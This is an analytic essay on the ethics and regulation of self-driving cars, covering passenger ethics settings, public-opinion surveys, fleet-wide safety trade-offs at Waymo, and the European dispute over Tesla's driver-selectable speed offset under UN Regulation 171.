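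*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues from both duties and consequences that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. The proposal is attractive because nobody would decide in advance whose life to favour. But the car's behaviour would still determine who dies at the tunnel. If it braked hard and stayed in its lane, the child would die and Steve would live, as in egoistic mode. Braking in lane may be a good rule, since other road users can predict it, but if every car follows it, it works like a mandatory setting.

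### What people told the surveys in 2015

The best-known evidence on what the public wants is more than a decade old. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys run between June and November 2015, before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, for a total of 1,928. They were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and were paid 25 cents each.

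In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved. Most participants therefore thought the number of people saved mattered, and did not think a car should always sacrifice its passenger for people outside.

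They were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, sometimes a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between different types of car. The car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

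The last two surveys covered regulation. Average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when a car could save ten people. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a mandate might cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would delay the adoption of cars that are safer overall than human drivers.

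The effect of mandating harm-minimising cars depends on how many buyers the mandate puts off. Suppose that a human-driven car creates 10 units of risk, a selfish self-driving car 5 and a harm-minimising one 3. If 70 per cent of drivers would switch to selfish cars without a mandate, the average risk is 6.5 units per car. The mandate would lower that average only if more than half of all drivers still switched. If the share switching fell in proportion to the survey ratings, from 70 per cent to about 25 per cent, the mandate would raise the average to about 8.25 units.

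There is little reason to expect sales to follow the ratings so closely. Participants read vivid descriptions of a death that was certain and then answered questions about a purchase, whereas an actual buyer would weigh tiny differences in risk along with price and comfort. Participants on Mechanical Turk may not be representative of Americans, let alone people in other countries. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that opinions so early in a public debate might change.

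In later experiments, Bergmann et al. (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put participants in virtual reality driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. This makes the gap between public morality and private choice look less fixed than the purchase ratings suggest, although participants were in no real danger in the simulator.

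In another virtual-reality experiment, people judging from a pedestrian's position preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than themselves. They showed no such bias when the choice was between themselves and other pedestrians. Pedestrians can therefore be partial too, so letting them set the knob would not be fair either. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) examines what role, if any, such preferences should have in the ethics of self-driving cars. Lawmakers can learn from a survey that a rule will be unpopular, but not that a pedestrian's life is worth less than a customer's.

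### People who did not create the risk

Germany's transport ministry asked an ethics commission for guidance in 2016, and the commission reported the following year. Its rules for unavoidable accidents forbid any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't. The commission opposed a standard procedure for resolving true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another.

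The rule about uninvolved people would forbid an egoistic car from swerving onto the pavement and killing a bystander to save its passenger. The passenger has brought a heavy machine onto the street and gains from the journey, while the bystander has done neither. It is less clear how the rule applies to the child at the tunnel. She is on foot and almost no danger to anyone, which suggests that she is uninvolved, but she did run into the car's path.

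The rule also conflicts with minimising harm. A harm-minimising car would hit one person on the pavement if that would save the five people aboard. A German commissioner could answer that people on the pavement need to know that no car will ever be programmed to swerve into them, however many passengers it carries. That seems right, and a calculation of average risk leaves out this kind of security. But a defender of the rule has to accept that it will lead to more deaths in the rare cases where swerving would save more people than it kills.

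*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes how the commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, the first comprehensive national law of its kind. The Act bars cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics, but it omits the commission's rule about uninvolved people, which lawmakers found harder to agree on.

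### From lives to minutes

Passengers will face a dilemma like the tunnel far less often than ordinary choices, such as how much room the car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist or how long it waits at a blind crossing. Here the passenger gains time, while the person outside bears much of the risk. The arguments for letting the passenger favour herself are weaker because she can't plead necessity when she only wants to save 20 seconds. Like the child, the cyclist can't consent to the risk.

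A cyclist's risk also depends on the settings that passengers choose in the cars that overtake her. If one car in ten is set to accept ten times the default risk when overtaking, and the rest keep to the default, her total risk is 1.9 times what it would be if they all used the default.

Some of the relevant settings are in parts of the car that passengers would not think of as ethical. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) studies how a car's camera software classifies what is in view. The software gives each possibility a probability, and a decision rule turns the probabilities into an answer. In one example, the software gives a 60 per cent probability to an empty street and 40 per cent to a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there, answering "street" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and answering "dog" has an expected loss of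 0.6. The software should therefore report a dog, even though the street is probably empty.

The calculation used for emergency care referrals also applies to pedestrians. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that one is present is above 1 per cent. A threshold this low protects more people but causes more false alarms, which delay the passenger and can be dangerous if another car is close behind. Standard software picks the most likely answer, so an engineer who uses it without considering the question has in effect treated missing a pedestrian as no worse than stopping unnecessarily.

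Chan and colleagues asked the public to set these costs in an online survey between June 2019 and November 2020, and received 5,045 proposals. People who answered as passengers gave significantly different costs from those who answered as road users outside the car. The differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians at distances where missing one would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues do not recommend building the survey's answers into cars, and a real car has other sensors that might catch what its camera misses. But the result shows that a passenger who asks for fewer unnecessary stops could put pedestrians in more danger without choosing to sacrifice one. A regulator who wanted to prevent that would have to check the detection threshold as well as speed and braking.

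## One trade-off chosen by a company for a whole fleet

A company that runs driverless taxis can avoid arguments over passenger settings by using one trade-off between safety and speed in every car. A cyclist then faces the same danger from a passing taxi whoever is riding in it. But the company decides for everyone how much danger is acceptable to save a minute. Across the fleet, a risk too small for any one driver to think about adds up to a number of injuries that the company can predict.

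### Half a million left turns a day

The philosopher Himmelreich uses the example of an unprotected left turn, in which a car without a green arrow has to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. Turning into a shorter gap saves the passengers time but puts them, the oncoming driver and anyone on the crossing at greater risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a five-second gap instead of a seven-second one saves six seconds per turn on average and adds a 1-in-10-million chance of injuring someone. The table compares a person who makes four such turns a day for 50 years with a company whose 10,000 taxis each make 50 a day:

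| | One driver in 50 years | The fleet in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns | 73,000 | 182.5 million |
| Time saved | 5 days | 35 years |
| Expected extra injuries | 0.007 | 18 |
| Chance of no extra injuries | 99.3% | About 1 in 84 million |

Both columns have the same rate, a million minutes per injury. If 125,000 human drivers made the fleet's turns and accepted the same gap, they would also injure about 18 more people a year, so the size of the fleet does not make the shorter gap wrong. It does change who can foresee the injuries and prevent them. As Himmelreich puts it in The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, "Algorithms become policy." One engineer could prevent all 18 injuries by changing a number, while none of the 125,000 drivers could make a noticeable difference alone.

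Mistakes also affect the whole fleet. Some human drivers overestimate the danger of a gap and others underestimate it, so their errors partly offset each other. If the company's engineers underestimate the added risk by a factor of five, every car shares the error and about 91 people a year get hurt. The company would find out quickly, because it would see seven or eight extra injuries in the first month instead of the one or two it expected. A company with 100 taxis and the same fault would injure about one extra person a year, and could attribute that to bad luck for a long time.

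The company is still choosing a trade-off if it tells the cars to wait whenever they are in doubt. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" do not avoid the ethical questions this raises. A taxi that waits too long may tempt the driver behind to swing around it, and one that brakes halfway through the turn stops in the path of oncoming cars.

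### Why a theory or a survey can't pick the gap

In the example, the shorter gap saves six seconds ten million times for each person it injures. A utilitarian would add up the seconds and compare the total with the injury. Someone else might hold that no number of six-second delays, each trivial to the person delayed, can outweigh a broken spine. A third person might reply that nearly everyone would accept a 1-in-10-million risk to save six seconds, so nobody can complain about a rule that applies this trade-off to everyone. That reply is convincing for people who ride in the taxis about as much as they walk in front of them, but much less so for a pedestrian who never takes a taxi and so saves no time.

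All three could disagree about values without being ignorant, selfish or illogical. Political philosophers call this reasonable pluralism. Himmelreich therefore opposes deducing the car's behaviour from a single moral theory. The choice of gap is a collective decision, and people who reject the theory would have to live with the result.

He does not expect social science to give complete answers either. A survey might find that 55 per cent of residents prefer the shorter gap, but it would not show whether they are entitled to impose the extra danger on the other 45 per cent, or whether pedestrians' answers should count for more because they gain nothing. The result could also depend on whether the question gave the risk as 1 in 10 million or as 18 injuries a year, although both describe the same gap.

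Paulo and colleagues are more hopeful about surveys. They argue that regulators should take into account findings such as those of the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the public's moral preferences about self-driving cars. This is compatible with Himmelreich's view, since a regulator can consult a survey without following it. The regulator might learn, for instance, that residents mind being startled on a crossing far more than engineers had assumed.

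Himmelreich adds two concerns, human agency and legitimacy. Agency matters because people have an interest in controlling how a machine treats them, even when an expert would choose better. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to make a decision that binds others. A taxi company might pick the same gap a city council would, but residents could have objected at a council hearing and can vote the councillors out. They have no such power over the company, and pedestrians who aren't its customers can't respond by switching to a competitor.

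Letting the public help write a fixed objective can give it more legitimacy. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) describes a proposal for "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of the behaviour society wants from self-driving cars, with input from affected communities. This seems manageable for a single number. A council could publish three candidate gaps, with the expected delays and injuries for each, and let residents vote. Consulting residents on every weight in the software would be impractical, so somebody would still have to decide which numbers matter enough to put to them.

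### How much passenger settings would help

Himmelreich's suggestion that passengers set some of the car's parameters does more for their agency than for the safety of the people a fleet endangers. Suppose passengers could choose between the two gaps, but only one in ten ever changed the default. There would be about 16 extra injuries a year if the default were the shorter gap and about two if it were the longer one, so the company would still determine most of the outcome by choosing the default. Even if every passenger chose deliberately, none of them would have considered the total number of injuries resulting from their combined choices.

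Passenger settings work better when they don't shift danger onto other people. A nervous passenger could accept a longer trip in exchange for a route that has a left-turn arrow or replaces the left turn with three right turns. A public authority could set the minimum gap in oncoming traffic for a left turn and let passengers ask for a larger one. Drivers behind the taxi would lose a few seconds, which is easier to justify than exposing them to more risk.

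### A second trade-off inside the car's computer

Even a perfectly designed slider would not let a passenger control how long the car's computer spends checking what is on the road. Cooper and Levy argue that accuracy and speed conflict because the car is a distributed system, a network of sensors and computers that each hold part of the information. They borrow an analogy from a classic computing paper, in which several photographers try to capture a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one photograph. The photographers may count a bird twice unless they take the time to join their pictures carefully.

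Other systems make the same trade-off with less at stake. A social media site shows comments immediately, even if a few appear in the wrong order, while a cash machine makes customers wait until the bank has confirmed their balance. Neither approach suits a car in every situation. Cooper and Levy suggest that on an empty country road, it may be safer to take time to check whether a pedestrian is in the distance. On a busy city street, an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic.

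How long a car can safely take to decide depends heavily on its surroundings. As a rough example, suppose a car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 mph, with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it stops half a metre short of her if it takes half a second to decide. If it takes a full second, it hits her at about 21 mph. At 60 mph on a country road, with a possible pedestrian 150 metres ahead, it can spend more than three seconds checking and still stop in time. Deciding too fast can also be dangerous, because a car that slams on its brakes for a plastic bag may injure its passenger.

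The car can also slow down before its computer reaches a decision, which gives the computer more time to get it right. Cooper and Levy think slowing down would probably have been safe in the 2018 Uber crash, because there were no other cars on the road. A company that makes its cars drive faster or closer to people leaves their computers less time to check, even if it doesn't change the software that does the checking.

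Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that measure how much a car's sensors disagree and for how long. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, could use these tools before deployment to write standards for handling disagreement. A standard might require a car to start slowing if its sensors still disagree after a third of a second about whether someone is in its path, with different limits for motorways and city streets. Cooper and Levy contrast NHTSA with the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires clinical data before a drug goes on sale. NHTSA would need new powers to do anything similar.

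After a crash, the same tools could help investigators distinguish a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed from a software bug or a broken sensor. Without them, a manufacturer could excuse careless engineering as an unavoidable trade-off. Cooper and Levy have some grounds for suspicion, since Volkswagen used software to misrepresent its diesel cars' emissions for years before this came out in 2015.

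Investigators also need a record of what the car's computers were doing, but detailed logging uses computing power that the car needs for driving. Regulators would therefore have to specify in advance what a car must record. Clear records would make lawsuits cheaper for injured people, because their lawyers might need fewer experts to explain what went wrong.

The proposal depends on tools that Cooper and Levy were asking others to build. It may also be hard to apply to a car in which one large neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because the car may have no separate step for reconciling data from its sensors. A regulator could still put a dummy pedestrian in front of any car and time its reaction.

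### The case for one setting

A fixed objective is easier to test because every mile the fleet drives provides evidence about the same setting. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries.

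In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the IIHS cautioned that the sample was relatively small. Splitting the fleet's mileage among ten driving styles would have created the same problem everywhere, because each style would have had about 5 million miles on average. Researchers might then have struggled to tell a dangerous style from an unlucky one. Even a single setting can be tested only if the company publishes its mileage. Waymo does this voluntarily, so the IIHS could calculate its crash rate, but other companies don't have to do the same.

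A single setting also makes a fleet more predictable for people outside the vehicles. Pedestrians can learn from experience how a company's taxis behave at crossings, but they couldn't see a setting that each passenger had chosen.

A single trade-off for a whole fleet can also protect people more equally. Himmelreich's article in The Conversation cites researchers in Portland who found that black pedestrians waiting to cross had twice as many cars pass them as white pedestrians did, and waited a third longer. A fleet with one rule can avoid this disparity if its makers don't train it to imitate those drivers.

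Engineers can include equality of risk in the formula. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built penalises the average risk to road users and also the differences between their risks. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.020 and the passenger none, while another gives each of them 0.012. The first path has a lower average risk (0.010 compared with 0.012), but the two people's risks differ by 0.020, while on the second path they are equal. If the two penalties have equal weight, the first path scores 0.030 and the second 0.012, so the car takes the second. The code is public, so people can dispute the weights.

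Without regulation, a company might not protect everyone equally. American courts base compensation for a death partly on lost income, so a company that wanted only to minimise its payouts would have its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods. Regulators should check that a company uses the same trade-off across a city.

The simplest advantage is accountability. If one company chose the trade-off for every taxi, an injured cyclist knows who chose it, and the company can't blame the passenger for asking to go faster. Passengers may not lose much either, since a well-chosen fixed objective earned as much trust as a personalised one in the search-mission experiments.

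### The company's reasons for going faster

The strongest criticism of a fixed objective is that a private firm whose interests differ from the public's chooses it for everyone. In the left-turn example, the shorter gap frees about 304,000 hours of taxi time a year. If an hour brings in $30, that is worth about $9.1 million, or $500,000 for each extra injury. A company that considered only its profits would choose the shorter gap as long as an injury cost it less than that. Its choice would depend on what courts made it pay, which may be far from the value residents place on preventing an injury.

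Waymo has recently changed how its cars drive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the taxis now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. It also reports that cars have made illegal U-turns and slowed at stop signs without fully stopping.

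Waymo made its cars more aggressive, and people reacted differently. A San Francisco resident who had once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car used to avoid taking one downtown, but now rides there happily. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was less pleased when a Waymo started to accelerate just after he had walked past the front of it at a crossing. He guessed the reason correctly, but his surprise shows a limit to the argument from predictability. An objective fixed by the company is the same for every user, but a software update can change it overnight, and people who had learned the old behaviour may get no warning.

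Ludwick's reason may well be good. A taxi that blocks a street delays everyone behind it, perhaps including an ambulance, so more assertive driving need not make a city more dangerous overall. But "confidently assertive" doesn't specify how close a car may come to a pedestrian, or how much danger Waymo would accept to save its passengers a minute. The trade-off can't be inferred from the IIHS figures either. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76 per cent in Phoenix and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, but the cities' streets and drivers differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to assertiveness.

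The other common criticism, that a single trade-off suits few people, is weaker when the risk falls on people outside the car. Pedestrians mostly share an interest in not being hit, even though passengers differ widely in how much they value a minute. Different places do need different settings, since a level of caution that works on a wide suburban road may leave a car unable to cross a crowded downtown junction. A company can adjust for place without letting hurried passengers endanger anyone, and local residents could have a say in the adjustment.

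They would need more information than a crash rate. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, a 2026 opinion article in Streetsblog USA, notes that crash statistics miss problems such as robotaxis that block bike lanes or pass school buses. It proposes a plain-language "safety contract" that explains how the cars behave around pedestrians, cyclists and emergency workers, and asks regulators to test that behaviour. In July 2026, NHTSA announced it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which would be an obvious place for such a requirement. A useful contract would include numbers, such as the shortest gap a taxi accepts, and the company would have to publish any change before installing it.

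At present, American regulators mostly step in after the company has made its choice. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a review on 9 October 2026 of a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not confirmed the allegation or decided whether to grant the petition. If a rule in the shared software is responsible, it could affect every school on the taxis' routes.

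## Drivers who tell the car to exceed the speed limit

Tesla decides how its robotaxis drive, but people who own a Tesla can make part of that decision for their own cars. The company's driver-assistance system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD in the United States, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The driver can also have it exceed the speed limit, and European governments have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether drivers should be able to do this.

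### From Sloth to Mad Max

American drivers choose among five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Just Auto, the profiles range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. A driver who picks Hurry because she is late can't tell from the name how much extra danger she is accepting or who will face it.

In October 2025, soon after Tesla brought back its Mad Max driving profile, NHTSA asked the company for information about it. The agency added that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. It had also opened a wider investigation that month into reports that FSD broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights. The request for information was not a finding that the profile is unsafe, and the statement about responsibility doesn't settle whether Tesla should offer a profile that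 speeds.

In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because FSD could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and Tesla knew of no resulting crashes. After meetings with NHTSA, the company removed the feature with a software update, even though the driver was responsible in that case too.

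Rolling slowly through an empty junction is probably less dangerous than driving well above the limit on a busy street. A safety principle is therefore unlikely to explain why rolling through is forbidden while speeding is left to the driver. Habit is a likelier explanation, since many people treat speed limits as approximate but stop signs as absolute.

### An offset and a moving ceiling

Tesla does not offer these profiles in Europe. Claims Journal (2026) reports that drivers there get two other functions, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed.

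Speed Offset lets the driver choose a percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit it detects. Drivers could at first choose up to 50 per cent, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that the chosen percentage is a maximum, not a target, so the car still adjusts its speed to the situation.

Contextual Max Speed changes the car's maximum speed without asking the driver. Traficom describes it as a way to follow other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. In *Article 39*, its published case for European approval, Tesla describes the function more broadly and asks for permission to match the surrounding traffic in certain cases "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Tesla's software then decides how far to exceed the limit, based partly on other people's driving,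 whereas the driver makes that choice when using the offset.

Neither function is much use on a fast motorway. In Finland the system cannot exceed the motorway maximum of 120 km/h, whatever the driver has selected. The offset therefore has no effect on a 120 km/h road with no pedestrians, but the full percentage applies in a town centre.

### What 5 kilometres at a higher speed costs

Suppose a driver covers 5 km in a 50 km/h zone at a steady speed. The table shows how much time an offset saves her and how much it adds to the car's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of the speed. The last column covers a case where a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead and the car, after one second, brakes at 7 m/s².

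| Offset | Speed | Time for 5 km | Time saved | Added kinetic energy | Speed when it reaches the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 6 min | – | – | Stops just short |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 5 min 27 s | 33 s | 21% | 27 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 4 min | 2 min | 125% | 66 km/h |

Driving 5 km/h faster can turn a near miss into a collision at 27 km/h, because the car travels further before it starts to brake and then needs a longer distance to stop. Setting the car to exceed the limit by 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent saves less than four times as much time but adds about six times as much kinetic energy.

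The trade-off between time and safety is usually worse in real traffic, because red lights and queues cancel some of the time saved, while the car still has the extra kinetic energy whenever it reaches the higher speed. A driver who speeds between two red lights may save no time.

Pedestrians also have less time to get out of the way. If a car is 60 metres away when someone starts to cross, it will reach her in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.9 seconds at 75 km/h. She can't see what offset the driver has chosen. Human drivers speed too, so she should never rely entirely on the limit, but she has some reason to expect a computer to keep to it.

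The added risk is tiny for one driver on one trip but substantial across a continent. The Global Road Safety Facility (2020) cites an estimate by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) that lowering average speeds by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save about 2,000 lives a year. ETSC, a non-profit group in Brussels, became the offset's main critic.

### From Dutch approval to a possible vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. It used a European procedure for technology that does not meet existing rules, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is at least as safe as those rules require. Other countries could then accept the Dutch approval individually. For approval across the whole EU, a committee of national representatives must vote in favour, with a majority of at least 15 of the 27 member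 states representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

In a letter described in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, Sweden's Transport Administration said that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents the country on the committee, was still working out Sweden's position in June. Estonia had the same worry about speeding but approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

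Finland published its assessment on 23 June without reaching a decision. Traficom viewed the system positively overall and did not dispute Tesla's claimed safety benefits. But it noted that the offset also lets drivers speed intentionally, which may be very common with this system because speeding is very common in Finland. The agency also worried that software based on deep learning might handle situations outside its training poorly, such as a car going exceptionally fast for its surroundings at its driver's request.

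On 29 September, ETSC (2026) called on the European Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions, though it did not ask them to reject the whole system. A week later, the German transport minister announced a deal with Tesla to limit the offset to 10 per cent and promised to support rapid approval across the EU.

The Dutch approval soon reflected that deal. The RDW confirms on its news page that it has approved changes to the system, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes the RDW's statement of 3 November that the margin has been cut from 50 per cent to at most 10. The offset also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are now off by default, but the RDW did not specify which, so it is unclear whether Contextual Max Speed is one of them.

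Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that the committee would take up the matter on 15 December. A draft agenda mentioned a "possible vote", though neither the June nor the October agenda had led to one. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also described a vote on 15 December as possible. On 2 December, Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before an EU-wide approval.

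TechCentral.ie reports that Germany backs EU-wide approval, but France refuses to allow the current version. The Danish road authority says that if the EU refuses approval, the Dutch approval would end after six months, and the other countries that relied on it would have to withdraw theirs.

### What UN Regulation 171 forbids

ETSC bases its legal argument on UN Regulation 171, which sets rules for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Under one clause of the original 2024 text, published on EUR-Lex, the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the speed limit it has determined.

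The regulation lets drivers choose to speed in some cases. It requires the car to let the driver set a maximum speed and to show her a visual signal when she exceeds the speed limit, which would be unnecessary if she could never exceed it. But when the car enters a road with a limit below her chosen maximum, it must automatically drop to the new limit.

A driver might set 55 km/h on a main road with a limit of 50 and then turn into a 30 km/h zone outside a school. Under the regulation, the car slows to 30, and she has to make a new decision if she wants to go faster. With a 10 per cent offset, the car could go up to 33 km/h without a new decision, and with a 50 per cent offset it could go up to 45. The distinction is sensible, because a driver who decides on the spot can see the street and the children in it, while an offset applies a choice she made on one road to every other road on the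 trip.

The cut to 10 per cent does not answer this objection, since the clause contains no percentage. Resetting the offset to zero at each start helps more, because Tesla could argue that a setting the driver has to choose again for every trip is not a default. But the offset still applies when she turns off the main road towards the school during a single trip, which is the situation the rule about lower limits seems to address. The regulation also allows technically reasonable tolerances, for example for inaccurate speedometers, but a driver who asks for 10 per cent more speed is not correcting a measurement.

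The Dutch approval could have exempted the offset from the rule, but ETSC says that it didn't and that Tesla never asked for this exemption, according to Mannes in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*. Tesla's own summary supports the second claim. None of the five requested exemptions it lists mentions an offset set by the driver, though one covers adapting to the speed of surrounding traffic. ETSC's case against the contextual function is less clear-cut, because the group does not allege the same direct breach of the regulation there, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*.

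Most of these arguments had been raised before the regulation was finished. At a UN meeting in 2023, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' international association wanted drivers to decide on speed, because a system might misread a limit or the situation might be ambiguous. ETSC's representative saw no justification for letting drivers set a speed above the limit. Under the final text, drivers can make a choice for the road they are on, but not one that applies everywhere.

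### When the car misreads the limit

One reason for the offset is that the car sometimes registers a lower speed limit than the actual one. It could then travel too slowly for the road, and drivers behind it might brake hard or overtake dangerously. The offset is a poor way to solve this problem.

If a car misreads an 80 km/h limit as 50, the largest original offset would let it go no faster than 75 km/h, and the new cap no faster than 55. Speed limits usually differ by steps of 10 or 20 km/h, so a 10 per cent margin almost never makes up for a misread sign. The compromise has therefore removed most of the extra danger, but also most of this reason for having an offset.

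The offset also raises the car's maximum speed when the car has read the limit correctly or too high. A Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, found many cases where the car read the limit too high when it tested the system over about 400 km during three days in July. *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Its screen often gave the current limit as 50 km/h even while showing that the car had recognised a 30 km/h sign.

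The Belgian testers used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so their results are evidence of how well the car identifies limits, not of how drivers use the offset. But an offset would increase the error when the car reads a limit as too high. If the car mistook a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h one, a 10 per cent offset would let it travel at 55 km/h, and the original 50 per cent offset would have let it travel at 75. Even with the 10 per cent offset, a driver who thought she had asked for a little extra speed could be going nearly twice the limit.

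A better remedy would let the driver tell the car when it has the wrong speed limit. The software can check a factual claim such as "This road is 80, not 50" against its map or the next sign, whereas a wish to go 10 per cent faster is a preference that a correct map would not satisfy. Until Tesla gets the limits right, a driver stuck at 50 on an 80 km/h road can press the accelerator or set a maximum speed for that road.

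### Keeping up with traffic

Tesla also argues that a car travelling strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers ignore it. The Global Road Safety Facility's 2020 seminar paper reports that between 35 and 75 per cent of traffic on urban roads exceeded the limit, depending on the country. According to GlobalAutoRegs, research that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented at the 2023 UN meeting found more crashes on roads where vehicles' speeds varied widely.

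The traffic-flow argument for speeding is weakest on narrow town streets, where pedestrians are closest to the cars. If one car keeps to 50 km/h on a multi-lane road where everyone else does 60, the others have to change lanes to pass it, which creates some danger. On a narrow town street they can't easily pass, so they slow down behind it, which reduces both the average speed and the variation in speed.

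Tesla supports its request for Contextual Max Speed with 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles, and it almost never went faster than the fastest one. This is good evidence that the car follows the traffic around it, but not that the traffic was going at a safe speed. ETSC also objects that speeding cars are no guide to the limit.

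A car that follows the median speed also never lowers it. This hardly matters if only a few cars do it, but if half the cars on a road did, they would all speed up when human drivers did, and drivers who kept to the limit would have less influence on traffic speed than they do now. Designers could keep most of the benefit by letting the car exceed the limit by a few kilometres per hour on multi-lane roads but not in residential streets.

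EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) quotes an ETSC spokesperson who wanted a university to verify Tesla's safety data. Tesla cautions that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, congestion or time of day, so the results may reflect drivers switching the system on when driving is easier.

The Dutch authority RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. It also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging about common kinds of crash, but the distance is too short to show much about deaths. At about five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate in a fairly safe European country, one would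 expect only 0.12 deaths over that distance in ordinary driving. The total also doesn't separate trips with a large offset from trips with none.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that people will die if approval is delayed. If the system is as safe as Tesla claims, he is right. But the speed offset is a separate feature, which Tesla could remove with a software update, as it did with rolling stops. Tesla is therefore partly responsible for any delay caused by the dispute over the offset, because it has chosen to keep it.

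### Responsible for the choice, or entitled to make it

Officials who approved the system tend to answer worries about speeding by pointing to the driver. When the Belgian test came out, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". InsideEVs reports that Tesla takes a similar position on the offset, because the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers speed-warning systems, also holds that the driver is always responsible for following traffic rules, and treats the warning as best-effort help.

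Legal responsibility determines whom the police fine and whom a court may punish. Authority is the right to make a decision, and it gives other people a reason to accept that decision even if they would have decided differently. A person can be responsible for a decision without having the authority to make it. A burglar, for example, is responsible for a burglary but had no right to commit it. Similarly, if a driver sets a 50 per cent offset and hits a cyclist at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the law holds her responsible because she had no right to drive at that speed.

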